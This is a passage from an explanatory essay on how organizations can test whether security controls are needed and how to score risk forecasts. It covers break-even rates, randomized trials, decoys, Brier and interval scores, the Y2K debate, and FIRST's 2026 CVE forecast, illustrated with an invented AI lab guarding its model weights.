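4. New attacks can therefore add measures to the list of necessary ones, but no observation can take a measure off it.

Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. His experience does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because a thief could still guess the password tomorrow.

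Changing the definition of security doesn't help a company test whether its precautions are needed. If the company calls a system secure when it meets ten goals, a successful attack can show that ten were not enough, but nothing can show that nine would have been enough. If the company calls a system insecure whenever harm is possible, every gap makes the system insecure by definition, so the company learns nothing from that label about whether harm will occur.

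The list can even become impossible to follow. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one site from exposing the others, but there may be other ways to do so. Someone with 100 accounts who treats it as necessary, and also insists on random 40-bit passwords, has to memorize 4,000 random bits, plus about 525 more to know which password goes with which account. Herley compares this to learning the first 1,362 places of pi. An AI laboratory could similarly adopt two rules that might each defeat some attack but that no system can satisfy together: its weights must sit on a network with no outside connection, and an outside firm must monitor every access in real time.

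In the lecture *Uncertainty in security*, Martijn Dekker (2025), security chief of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, applied the argument to removing controls. Managers readily believe that a new control adds security. When someone proposes to remove one, nobody can refute the objection that the company would be less secure without it. European rules that make executives personally liable for some security failings give them another reason to keep existing controls. Dekker expects unneeded controls to pile up until they weaken the systems they protect.

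Security products can do harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The crash shows the danger of one widely used product, but it doesn't show that companies have too many controls. Dekker does not measure how many controls are surplus, and lists ways to identify surplus controls as a subject for research.

### Claims that evidence can refute

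Herley's argument applies to claims that a measure is necessary when those claims have no time limit. Evidence can't refute "someone will steal the weights" unless the claim includes a deadline, such as "within five years". Evidence can also refute a claim that a measure lowers a stated rate by a stated amount.

Suppose the company gives a new login device to a random half of its staff and expects it to halve credential thefts. The staff without it would suffer about 25 thefts a year and the others 12 or 13. A standard statistical test needs about 70 thefts to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, so the company would probably know in about two years. If a measure were expected to halve thefts of model weights that happen once in 31 years, the same comparison between two identical companies would take about 1,400 years, so counting thefts would not be a practical way to test that claim,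 even though it could also be refuted.

The claim that a measure improves security is much harder to test. If people with and without the measure fare equally well, its supporters can still reasonably give three replies. The measure may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats do. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. The attack may also be so rare that the study missed the effect. If it hits one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of users for several years to see any effect. Herley proposes stating beforehand the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, if supporters say that a login device will stop a thief who already has the password, testers can take a password and try to log in.

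Herley and van Oorschot found in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017) that security experts often relied on claims that evidence could not refute. They described many ways to justify adding a security measure but none to justify removing one. One example is the rule that passwords must contain digits and special characters. Its inventors expected it to push people toward random strings, but hardly anyone checked for three decades, and later studies found that it had not worked as expected.

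They also described a precaution that researchers had refuted. Companies used to make staff change their passwords every few months, on the assumption that an old password would then be useless to a thief. Researchers tested this and found that they could easily guess many of the new passwords from the old ones. In 2017, NIST advised organizations to stop requiring routine changes. Researchers could refute this measure because its supporters had assumed something specific about how it worked.

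In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) replied that Herley and van Oorschot relied on an outdated philosophy of science. They argued that researchers seldom refute a claim with one decisive observation, and instead build up explanations from case studies, natural experiments, models and randomized trials. Withdrawing a control then looks more achievable, because a company would need only enough evidence to judge that the control costs more than it saves, not proof that it is unnecessary. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of studies that measured how well defenses work, even found that reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers consistently ranked first, followed by installing software fixes quickly.

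Böhme accepts that no defense is final and recommends a cycle in which researchers look for an attack that gets through, repair both the system and the defense, and start again. This is a good way to find out that defenses are insufficient, but it does little to show that any of them is unnecessary, so on its own it would make the list of defenses longer.

### The break-even rate

A company can avoid the question of necessity by working out a measure's break-even rate. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, did this for US spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their calculation amounts to:

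break-even rate = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart estimated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the September 11 attacks. They assumed that the extra spending halved the risk. An attack like the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 costs about $500 million, so the extra spending would break even if it prevented 150 such attacks a year out of 300 that would otherwise occur. For attacks on the scale of September 11, at $200 billion each, it would break even if three would otherwise occur every four years. Mueller and Stewart considered these rates implausibly high and concluded that the increase had probably been too large.

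They judged the FBI more favorably. Its counterterrorism work cost $3 billion a year, and if it removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack like September 11 every 60 years. They thought some people would find that plausible.

The results depend heavily on the inputs. An earlier paper, *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011), put the break-even figure at 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, a type of attack that their later paper groups with Boston. The two papers' figures differ more than fivefold because they rest on different assumptions. Both figures were far above anything on record, so the conclusion stayed the same, but a difference that large could easily reverse a closer decision.

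US regulators use the method when they can't put a value on a rule's benefits. The White House budget office calls it a "threshold" analysis, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). RAND applied it to a rule on entering the United States by land because the data on benefits were too poor to compare them with costs in the usual way.

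The table shows how the invented company's break-even rate of 0.032 thefts a year changes if the measure is less effective or if the company counts the $2.5 billion that a theft might cost outsiders.

| Loss per theft (invented) | Measure prevents 10% of thefts | Measure prevents 25% | Measure prevents 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (company only) | One theft in 6 years | One in 16 years | One in 31 years |
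| $3 billion (with outsiders) | One in 38 years | One in 94 years | One in 188 years |

The company can't find out by waiting whether its theft rate is above or below the break-even rate of 0.032 a year. By the rule of three, it would need about 94 years without a theft to rule out a rate that high at the usual 95% level. If it buys the measure, it would need about 188 years, because the measure halves the number of thefts it could observe. A theft wouldn't show that the rate is above break-even either, because at exactly the break-even rate there is a 15% chance of at least one theft in five years without the measure.

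However, the table also shows that the company doesn't always need to know the rate. If a test found that the measure prevents only 10% of thefts, the measure would pay for itself only if thieves would otherwise succeed at least once every six years. People who disagree about whether thefts happen once in 50 years or once in 500 could then agree to drop it.

### Tests that give an answer sooner

Effectiveness is the easiest part to test, because the company can supply the attacks itself. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) did this for phishing training, which many companies treat as necessary. They randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization to groups that saw different material after falling for a message, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. The training reduced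 failures by only 1.7%, according to Witts in *Phishing Training Falls Short*. SC Media notes that insurers often require such training, so a company might have to keep paying for it even after seeing the result.

An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), showed a training page to half of the participants when they fell for a simulated message. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more dangerous messages, compared with 647 in the other half. A measure that looks harmless can therefore make things worse, and a company that only adds measures would not discover this. Together, the two experiments are good evidence against spending much on these forms of training, though they don't show that all training is useless, and clicks on simulated messages are not breaches.

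The company could test its $8 million measure by hiring experts to attempt thefts from two copies of its network, one with the measure and one without, both holding worthless files. If half of the attempts succeed without the measure, confirming that it cuts the success rate to a quarter of attempts would take nearly 60 attempts on each copy. Sixty attempts by one team using the same method would provide much weaker evidence. AI agents could make varied attempts more cheaply, but the network would have to be completely sealed off, as Anthropic's intrusions showed. The European Union already requires many financial firms to undergo simulated attacks, but a test on a single system reveals its weak points without showing how much any one defense contributes.

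Some measures can't be tried on a copy because they depend on how real staff behave. A company can introduce these in stages, using what medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. NIH explains that every group in such a trial starts without the measure, and groups switch to it at set times, in random order, until all have it. The groups still waiting serve as the comparison. *Model-robust standardization in stepped wedge designs* (2025) describes the design as widely used in research on healthcare delivery. The design suits precautionary measures because every group eventually gets the protection.

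When testing whether a control works, it is important to introduce it to departments in random order. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), companies had fewer breaches the more of their computers ran software that detects and responds to intrusions, with a further reduction for each additional 25% of coverage. The software may have caused the reduction, or companies that install it everywhere may be more careful in general. If each company had chosen at random which departments got the software first, carefulness could not explain a difference between departments. A company could also withdraw a control from departments one at a time, in random order, and restore it if incidents rise.

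When thefts are rare, decoys can provide events to count from earlier in an attack, as Anthropic's fake weight files were meant to do. In the scenario model of threat B without AI, intruders enter the network 0.8 times a year but complete a theft only 0.02 times a year. If every intruder touched a decoy soon after entering, less than four years without an alarm would be enough to reject the estimate of 0.8. Rejecting the estimate of 0.02 by counting only thefts would take 150 years without one.

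The absence of alarms from a decoy is informative only if intruders would have touched it. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025), a framework for planning security tests, therefore asks whether monitoring is good enough to interpret a result, and treats an inconclusive test as evidence of neither success nor failure. The company could have its hired experts attack without telling them about the decoys. If only half of the experts set off an alarm, the company would need twice as many years without alarms to support the same conclusion.

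Near misses help show whether a break-even rate is realistic. Mueller and Stewart examined 54 known cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States in the twelve years after September 11. The attackers killed 19 people, and few of the foiled plots seemed capable of causing $500 million in damage. Mueller and Stewart doubted that officials had kept bigger plots secret, because agencies usually publicized their successes. They also doubted that security had deterred many people from plotting at all, because there were few plots even in the months before the new defenses were working. This second argument is weaker, since people who were deterred leave no trace.

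A company has an advantage here because it can record which control stopped each intruder and how far the intruder got. In the scenario model, someone who has reached the weights has a 25% chance of copying them out. Stopping one such person avoids an expected loss of $125 million, which is more than the measure costs over 15 years. The company should credit the measure with the full amount only if no later control would have stopped the same intruder.

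Some measures deserve adoption before any of these tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) ranks limiting the damage an AI agent can do as the most important of its recommended practices, although only two reports of real incidents support it. The case for it rests on a mechanism engineers can inspect. If one credential lets an agent change both a company's live data and its backups, a single error can destroy both. Inspection can't show how often that will happen, but engineers can use it to confirm or refute that the danger exists, and to check that a redesign has removed it, without waiting for an incident.

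### Removal conditions written in advance

In an interview, IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley advised managers to describe what evidence would convince them that a policy was wrong. It is best to do this before buying a measure, when nobody has yet built a career on it. The invented company might agree on these conditions for its $8 million measure:

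| Finding at the yearly review (all figures invented) | New break-even rate | Decision agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated thefts show that it stops only 10% of attempts that would otherwise succeed | One theft in 6 years | Withdraw it |
| Delays to staff raise its full cost to $20 million a year | One theft in 12 or 13 years | Look for a cheaper version |
| Free models catch up, so a theft would cost only $50 million | One theft in 3 years | Stop using it for those weights |
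| Another year has passed without a theft | No change | Keep it |

The last row prevents the company from dropping the measure just because it has been lucky or because the measure is working. The third row may apply most often in AI, where a model that is valuable today can soon have free competitors. Review dates also matter when threats grow, since a new kind of attack can make a good defense useless. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) states that "all security claims have a lifetime", because each claim holds only for a particular system and a particular idea of what attackers can do.

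*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a worked example of such conditions, though for studies that nobody has yet run. The paper lists, for each proposed benefit, a result that would count against it. For example, it proposes a noninferiority test to decide whether a cheaper setup is good enough, in which the testers fix in advance the largest loss of performance they would accept. Companies could use the same kind of test to decide whether to withdraw a control. They would ask whether removing it would do less harm than keeping it, since no test can establish that security is exactly as good without it.

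Cheap controls are the hardest to remove this way. A control that costs $300,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents three credential thefts a year, reducing the count from 53 to 50. Chance alone commonly moves that count by about seven, so the company could not detect the difference for decades. But it could test ten such controls together. To be worth their combined $3 million a year, they would have to reduce the count from 80 to 50. Withdrawing all ten from a random half of the staff would probably reveal a difference of that size within two years.

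## How a risk forecast is scored as too high or too low

At its yearly review, the invented company can check both its defenses and the forecasts that led it to buy them. An analyst's estimate of a 5% yearly chance that model weights would be stolen may have been about right, far too high or too low. The company can find out only if the analyst stated the forecast in a form that someone else can check, and many published predictions about AI security are not stated that way.

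### Turning a prediction into a forecast

Marcus Sachs is an engineer at the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit that publishes security guidance. In its *7 CIS Experts' 2026 Cybersecurity Predictions* (2025), he predicted that autonomous offensive AI would "emerge as a mainstream threat" in 2026. TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) repeated the prediction in January. Sachs expected attackers to automate phishing, the exploitation of software flaws and the spread from one machine to the next, with little or no human involvement.

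By the end of 2026, people could still disagree about whether this had come true. A supporter could cite Anthropic's finding that every class of attacker it investigated was using a largely autonomous method, and a skeptic could reply that nobody knows what share of all attacks this represents. Sachs's colleagues expected only "limited case-by-case examples" of AI-assisted malware in 2026, and without a definition of "mainstream", both predictions could be judged correct. A single case can't be the test either, because such cases may already exist when the forecast is made. When the research firm Forrester predicted nearly autonomous attacks by states in 2026, it cited cases that Anthropic and Google had already reported.

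A checkable forecast specifies the event, the deadline, the source that will be used to determine the outcome, a probability or interval, and the defenses assumed to be in place. The table shows Sachs's prediction rewritten in this form.

| Part | Original | Checkable version (all figures invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Autonomous offensive AI becomes a mainstream threat | In at least 5% of breaches, AI agents broke in and spread through the network without a person directing each step |
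| Deadline | 2026 | The breach happened by December 31, 2026 |
| Deciding source | None | Verizon's 2027 breach report, or the next threat report from the EU's cybersecurity agency if Verizon gives no figure. If neither does, the forecast is void |
| Probability | None | 30% |
| Interval | None | An 80% chance that the share is between 0.5% and 10% |
| Defenses assumed | None | Companies spend about as much on security as in 2025, and AI developers keep banning attackers' accounts |

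The 5% threshold is arbitrary, but everyone can see it before the results arrive. The source used to score the forecast matters just as much, because the rewritten forecast predicts what Verizon will record rather than how many such breaches happen.

Forrester's *Predictions 2026* came closer to this standard by predicting that a company's AI agents would cause a public breach and that employees would lose their jobs over it. Both events could be observed, but Forrester gave no probability, and someone would have to judge whether the breach led to the dismissals. Some predictions are easy to check but hardly worth checking, such as the prediction that AI would continue to dominate the headlines, which TechTarget found "already proving true just nine days into the year".

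The Center for Internet Security revisited its predictions in a mid-year podcast, *Episode 194* (2026). The published highlights list discussion topics, such as how AI agents change the cost of penetration tests, but include no verdict on any prediction.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are:

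Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Lower is better on both scores.

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is:

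q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Many simpler formulas lack this property. If the penalty were just the distance between p and y, someone who believed a theft had a 5% chance of happening would expect the smallest penalty by forecasting 0%.

The table shows the scores for four forecasts of an attack whose true probability is 5%.

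| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if not | Average Brier score | Log score if it happens | Log score if not | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 0.050 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

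The correct forecast of 5% scores best under both rules, but the rules put different forecasts second. A forecast of 0.1% is too low by a factor of 50 and still gets almost the best Brier score. The logarithmic score ranks it behind a forecast of 20%, which is too high by a factor of four. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so a company should choose its rule before it sees the results.

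For rare and very damaging attacks, the logarithmic score is usually the better choice because it heavily penalizes a forecaster who gives a very low probability to an attack that then happens. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that the penalty is infinite for someone who was certain and wrong. Organizers sometimes cap the penalty to keep one such mistake from deciding a contest. A US flu forecasting challenge did this, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) notes that the capped score is no longer proper.

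### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To check it, the company collects every threat an analyst gave a 5% chance and counts how many happened. Out of 100 such threats, about five should have happened.

An analyst can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose 10 of 100 threats materialize. One analyst gave every threat a 10% chance. Another gave 20 threats a 40% chance, of which eight materialized, and the other 80 a 2.5% chance, of which two materialized. Both analysts are perfectly calibrated, but only the second analyst's forecasts help the company decide which threats to spend money on. The second analyst also has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.068 compared with 0.09.

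### Scoring an interval

A probability suits an event that either happens or doesn't. For a count, such as the number of credential thefts or newly published CVEs in a year, a forecaster can give an interval instead. The interval score adds a penalty to the interval's width if the outcome falls outside it. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the nearest end, if y is outside)

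With an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and each theft outside the interval adds 10 points. The table scores three forecasts of threat A, the stolen credentials:

| 80% interval | Score if 50 thefts happen | Score if 25 happen | Score if 80 happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 10 | 210 | 260 |
| 30 to 70 | 40 | 90 | 140 |
| 0 to 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The narrow interval scores best if it is right and worst if it is wrong. The widest interval is never wrong here, but it always scores poorly because it gives the company so little information.

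Forecasters can also give a median and several intervals, and the weighted interval score rates them together with one number. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on predicting disease from wastewater, describes this score as the de facto standard for judging epidemic forecasts. Bracher and colleagues show that it splits into the widths of the intervals, the penalties for predicting too much and the penalties for predicting too little. A company could use this split to see whether an analyst's forecasts are mostly wrong in one direction.

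Unlike the logarithmic score, the weighted interval score also depends on how far off a forecast was. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one averaging 60 and the other 80, when 190 turn out to be needed. The lower forecast does slightly better on the logarithmic score because it was more spread out and gave 190 a little more probability. The higher forecast does better on the weighted interval score because it was closer. A hospital that prepared for the pessimistic end of the forecast would have had 118 beds using the lower forecast and 128 using the higher one, so the higher one would have been more useful.

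When losses have a heavy tail, the forecast error on a single theft like the one from Binance could outweigh all the other errors in the record. A company can reduce this effect by scoring the logarithm of the loss, so that a tenfold error counts the same at $1 million as at $1 billion.

### What counts as too high or too low

A single-number forecast is an overestimate if the outcome is lower and an underestimate if it is higher. But a small difference is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because an analyst who predicts 50 thefts a year may have the rate exactly right and still see 43 or 57 by chance.

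An interval is too high if the outcome falls below its lower end, and too low if the outcome exceeds its upper end. Even a perfect forecaster's 80% intervals should miss the outcome one time in five, about equally on each side. Out of 20 intervals, two outcomes below and two above would be normal. Eight below and none above would show that the forecaster tends to forecast too high.

The company can add up a set of probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that occurred. If an analyst gives each of 100 independent threats a 12% chance, the total is 12. If only five materialize, the forecasts were probably too high, since five or fewer would occur less than 2% of the time if the forecasts were right. The total can also match the number of events because the analyst overestimates some threats and underestimates others, so the company should make the same comparison within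 each group of similar probabilities.

A single outcome cannot refute a forecast that an attack has a 5% chance of happening. If the attack happens, the forecast allowed for that one time in 20. If it doesn't, that outcome is likely under a 5% forecast and only slightly more likely under a forecast of 1% or 0.1%. The outcome still provides some evidence when two forecasters disagree. If one said 50% and the other said 5%, an attack is ten times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

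To show that 5% forecasts are too high, an analyst needs many of them to pass without an event. If the events are independent and every forecast is right, the chance that none of n events happens is 0.95ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at 59 forecasts, where it is 4.8%. With 1% forecasts, it takes 299 to fall below 5%.

An underestimate can become apparent much sooner than an overestimate, which may go undetected for decades. If an analyst gives two independent events a 5% chance each and both happen, the chance of that was only 1 in 400 if the forecasts were right. A record of low forecasts can therefore quickly show that an analyst's estimates are far too low.

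Independence is also hard to find in AI security, where one new attack technique can decide many of the 59 forecasts at once.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it, but this is a bad way to find good forecasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that forecasters can win by always predicting catastrophe if people judge forecasts only when one has occurred.

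The consequences for forecasters can be severe. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists' acquittal became final only in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable from a signal and partly random. One forecaster saw the signal and used it perfectly, one ignored it and always predicted the long-run average, and an "extremist" saw the signal but always added 2.5 to the correct forecast.

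| Forecaster | Average error in all cases | Average error in the highest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Across all cases, the extremist's errors are about four times as large as the perfect forecaster's, but in the most extreme cases the extremist's errors are smaller than the perfect forecaster's. Forecasting with probabilities doesn't remove this problem, because the extremist also gets a better logarithmic score when only the extreme cases are counted.

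A hypothetical security example shows the same pattern. Suppose five of 100 threats materialize. An alarmist gave each threat a 90% chance, and a careful analyst gave each 5%. On the five threats that materialized, the alarmist has a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.90 for the careful analyst. On all 100 threats, the alarmist scores 0.77 and the careful analyst 0.05. People who look only at warnings about threats that never materialized make the opposite mistake, which favors forecasters who always predict low risk.

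The main remedy is to score every forecast, including those about threats that never materialized. A company can still look at subsets, but it should group the forecasts by the probability the analyst gave. For example, it can fairly examine all the threats an analyst rated above 20%, but examining only the threats that turned into attacks would be misleading.

A company that cares mostly about large losses can use a scoring rule that gives them more weight and is still proper. One such rule takes every loss level above a chosen threshold, computes the Brier score for whether the loss will stay below that level, and adds up the results. Cases without a large loss count too, so a false alarm worsens the forecaster's score. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster again scored better than the extremist under this rule, with 0.018 to 0.575, where lower is better. In some of the simulated comparisons,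 though, the ordinary logarithmic score was at least as good at separating good forecasts from bad ones.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Scoring every forecast doesn't help when a forecast changes its own outcome. If an analyst warns of an attack, the company spends money on defenses, and the attack then fails, the warning looks exaggerated. The defense effect therefore distorts forecasters' records as well as incident counts.

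Sometimes no single probability can be right, because the forecast changes the risk. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding if the company does nothing and a 3% chance if it buys a defense. The company will buy the defense if the forecast is 10% or more. Any such forecast is too high, because the purchase lowers the chance to 3%. Any lower forecast is too low, because the company does nothing and the chance stays at 30%.

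The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Fear of mass computer failures led to worldwide spending of $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). When the date came, people reported hundreds of faults but no serious disruption, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

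Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble at the date change. Neither did small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare. The research firm Gartner had expected 35% of the failures to come in 1999, as computers began to process dates in 2000. Since nobody reported a critical failure that year, Quiggin thought the best estimate for 2000 was zero. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the rest only if they failed.

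Thomas, who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work and so had a stake in the verdict, described tests in which engineers turned clocks forward on systems they had not repaired. At a Chrysler car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Some faults also remained after the repairs. Software at nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

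Thomas's figures also weaken the comparison with Italy. By one estimate, Italy spent about $97 per telephone line on Y2K in 1999, half the US figure of $195, so it had made some preparations. It could also use tools and corrected products that others had already paid for. Quiggin replied that Australia could have waited and done the same, though not every country could have waited for someone else to go first.

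The clock tests are the best evidence that the danger was real, because they show what some systems did without repairs. But tests also showed that parts of the forecast were far too high. The Senate committee reported that the expected failure rate for chips built into equipment fell from 2–3% in early 1999 to 0.001% by the end of the year, a factor of at least 2,000. At the food company Kraft, only about three of 832 industrial controllers had a date fault. Together, this evidence supports repairing critical systems much more than checking everything. The two sides disagree less on this than their verdicts suggest, since Quiggin accepted repairs to critical systems and Thomas conceded that some people had exaggerated the threat.

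The outcome is also uncertain. The committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Almost ten years later, Slate found that no government, private or academic body had, since the committee closed, investigated whether the money was well spent. Quiggin observed in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, that everyone had claimed victory and hardly anyone had changed their mind.

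A warning can also cause the harm it predicts. According to The Canberra Times, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat from Y2K was a loss of business and consumer confidence, which alarming forecasts could easily have made worse.

### Forecasts for each level of defense

An analyst can avoid most of this trouble by giving one forecast for each level of defense. In the earlier example, the analyst would say 30% without the defense and 3% with it. Both numbers can be right whatever the company decides, and the company needs both to work out what the defense is worth.

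A company either buys the defense or does not, so the analyst can use its outcome to score only one of the two forecasts. Scoring both requires a group of companies in which some buy the defense and others do not. Suppose the analyst makes the same two forecasts for 200 companies, and 100 of them buy the defense. The forecasts imply about 30 successful attacks on the undefended companies and three on the defended ones.

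| Successful attacks without the defense | Successful attacks with it | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | Both forecasts were about right |
| 4 | 3 | The analyst overestimated the threat |
| 28 | 25 | The analyst overestimated the defense |

If all 200 companies had bought the defense, only the middle column would exist, and the first two rows would look much the same.

Assigning the defense at random would keep the two groups alike in other ways, but the groups can still affect each other. In the Y2K case, countries that did little benefited from the work of those that did more, which made doing little look safer than it was. Attackers can have the opposite effect by moving from defended companies to undefended ones, which makes the defense look more valuable than it would be if everyone had it.

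Too few companies have leading models to check forecasts about the theft of a model's weights by comparing two groups. A staged attack on an unprotected copy can check only the forecast of whether an attempt would succeed.

### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

A measure can be worth buying even if the attack never comes. The invented company's measure costs $8 million a year and halves the chance of a theft that would cost $500 million. If the true chance without the measure is 5% a year, it saves $12.5 million a year on average, which is more than its price. But the chance that ten years pass with no theft is 60% without the measure and 78% with it. The company will therefore most likely spend $80 million and see no theft, even though buying the measure was a good decision.

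The more accurate forecast does not always lead to the better decision either. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance at 20% and another at 2%, when the truth is 5%. The second analyst is closer and will get better Brier and logarithmic scores on average. But the measure is worth buying if the chance is above about 3%, so the company would buy it on the first analyst's advice and refuse it on the second's. Refusing it would cost the company an average of $4.5 million a year.

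*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a scoring rule for this situation. The score depends only on whether a forecast falls above or below the level at which the decision changes, so 5% and 20% count as equally good here. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster can report a number that differs from their real estimate without penalty, as long as both are on the same side of that level. The rule is useful only for that one decision. If the price of the measure doubled, the break-even level would rise to about 6%, and the forecast of 20% would lead the company to overspend.

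People have long judged decisions by their results instead. Lerch and colleagues quote a Latin epigram from 1607 in which a badly advised but lucky man passes for wise, and a prudent but unlucky one passes for a fool. A fairer judgment considers what the decision-maker knew at the time. The Senate committee defended the Y2K spending this way, citing the testimony and research available to it in 1998 and early 1999. Quiggin applied the same standard in his criticism, arguing that the evidence for a cheaper approach was decisive by mid-1999.

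He also explained why few managers acted on that evidence. Someone who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would have gained little by being right and would have taken the blame for any breakdown. Overspending carried almost no risk of blame, because managers could always credit the repairs for a quiet New Year.

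## What scored forecasts of AI security show so far

Few forecasts about AI security give both a number and a deadline that has nearly arrived. One comes from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of emergency response teams from more than 800 companies, government bodies and universities. Each year it predicts how many software flaws will be added to the CVE catalog, a total that now depends heavily on how well AI tools find flaws. The total is a proxy for harm, so even a perfect forecast of it helps a company divide its budget only if more published flaws mean more attacks.

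### The 2026 forecast

In February, FIRST (2026) predicted a median of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the counting site CVE.ICU had reached 97,664 by November 14. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 a day earlier.

The median was clearly too low. With almost seven weeks left in the year, even the lower count was 64% above it. The error was already 39% of the actual count, compared with the 7.48% that FIRST reported for its previous forecast. In that forecast, FIRST (2025) predicted 45,505 CVEs, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026) reports that more than 49,100 appeared, and that FIRST's forecast for 2024 was more than 6,000 too low. FIRST's central figure has therefore been too low three years in a row. If each year's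 figure were independently as likely to be too high as too low, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

The insurer Coalition also forecast too few CVEs for 2024. It expected 34,888, as reported in Help Net Security's *CVE count set to rise by 25% in 2024*, but the actual number was 40,304, according to stack.watch's *2024 Security Vulnerability Report*.

It is too early to score the 2026 interval. There were nearly 17,500 new flaws in October, according to IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026). At that pace, CVE.ICU's count would pass the upper end of the interval around December 19 and finish the year near 124,000. If the pace slows, the count could stay inside. The two counts differ by about 3%, so whether the year's total falls inside the interval may depend on which count is used.

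The table uses the interval score, in which lower is better and each CVE by which the actual count falls outside a 90% interval adds 20 points. The interval in the second row is as narrow, relative to its median, as the range FIRST published for 2025.

| 90% interval | Score if the year ends at 110,000 | Score if it ends at 124,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's actual interval, 30,012 to 117,673 | 87,661 | 214,201 |
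| Hypothetical narrow interval, 53,500 to 65,300 | 905,800 | 1,185,800 |

FIRST's wide interval does far better in both cases. FIRST had switched to a new statistical model designed to capture the range of possible outcomes rather than the most accurate single number, and the change helped in the first year.

Both ends of FIRST's 90% interval are a factor of 1.98 from the median. If the forecast follows a log-normal curve, it implies a 12% chance of a total above 97,664 and about a 4% chance of one above 124,000. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, put the chance of exceeding the upper end at 10%, according to Computer Weekly (2026), which is twice the 5% implied by a centered 90% interval. The same curve implies about a one-in-three chance that 2026 would stay below 50,000 CVEs. FIRST's announcement nevertheless presented crossing 50,000 as certain, so a company that read only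 the headline would have thought the forecast more confident than it was.

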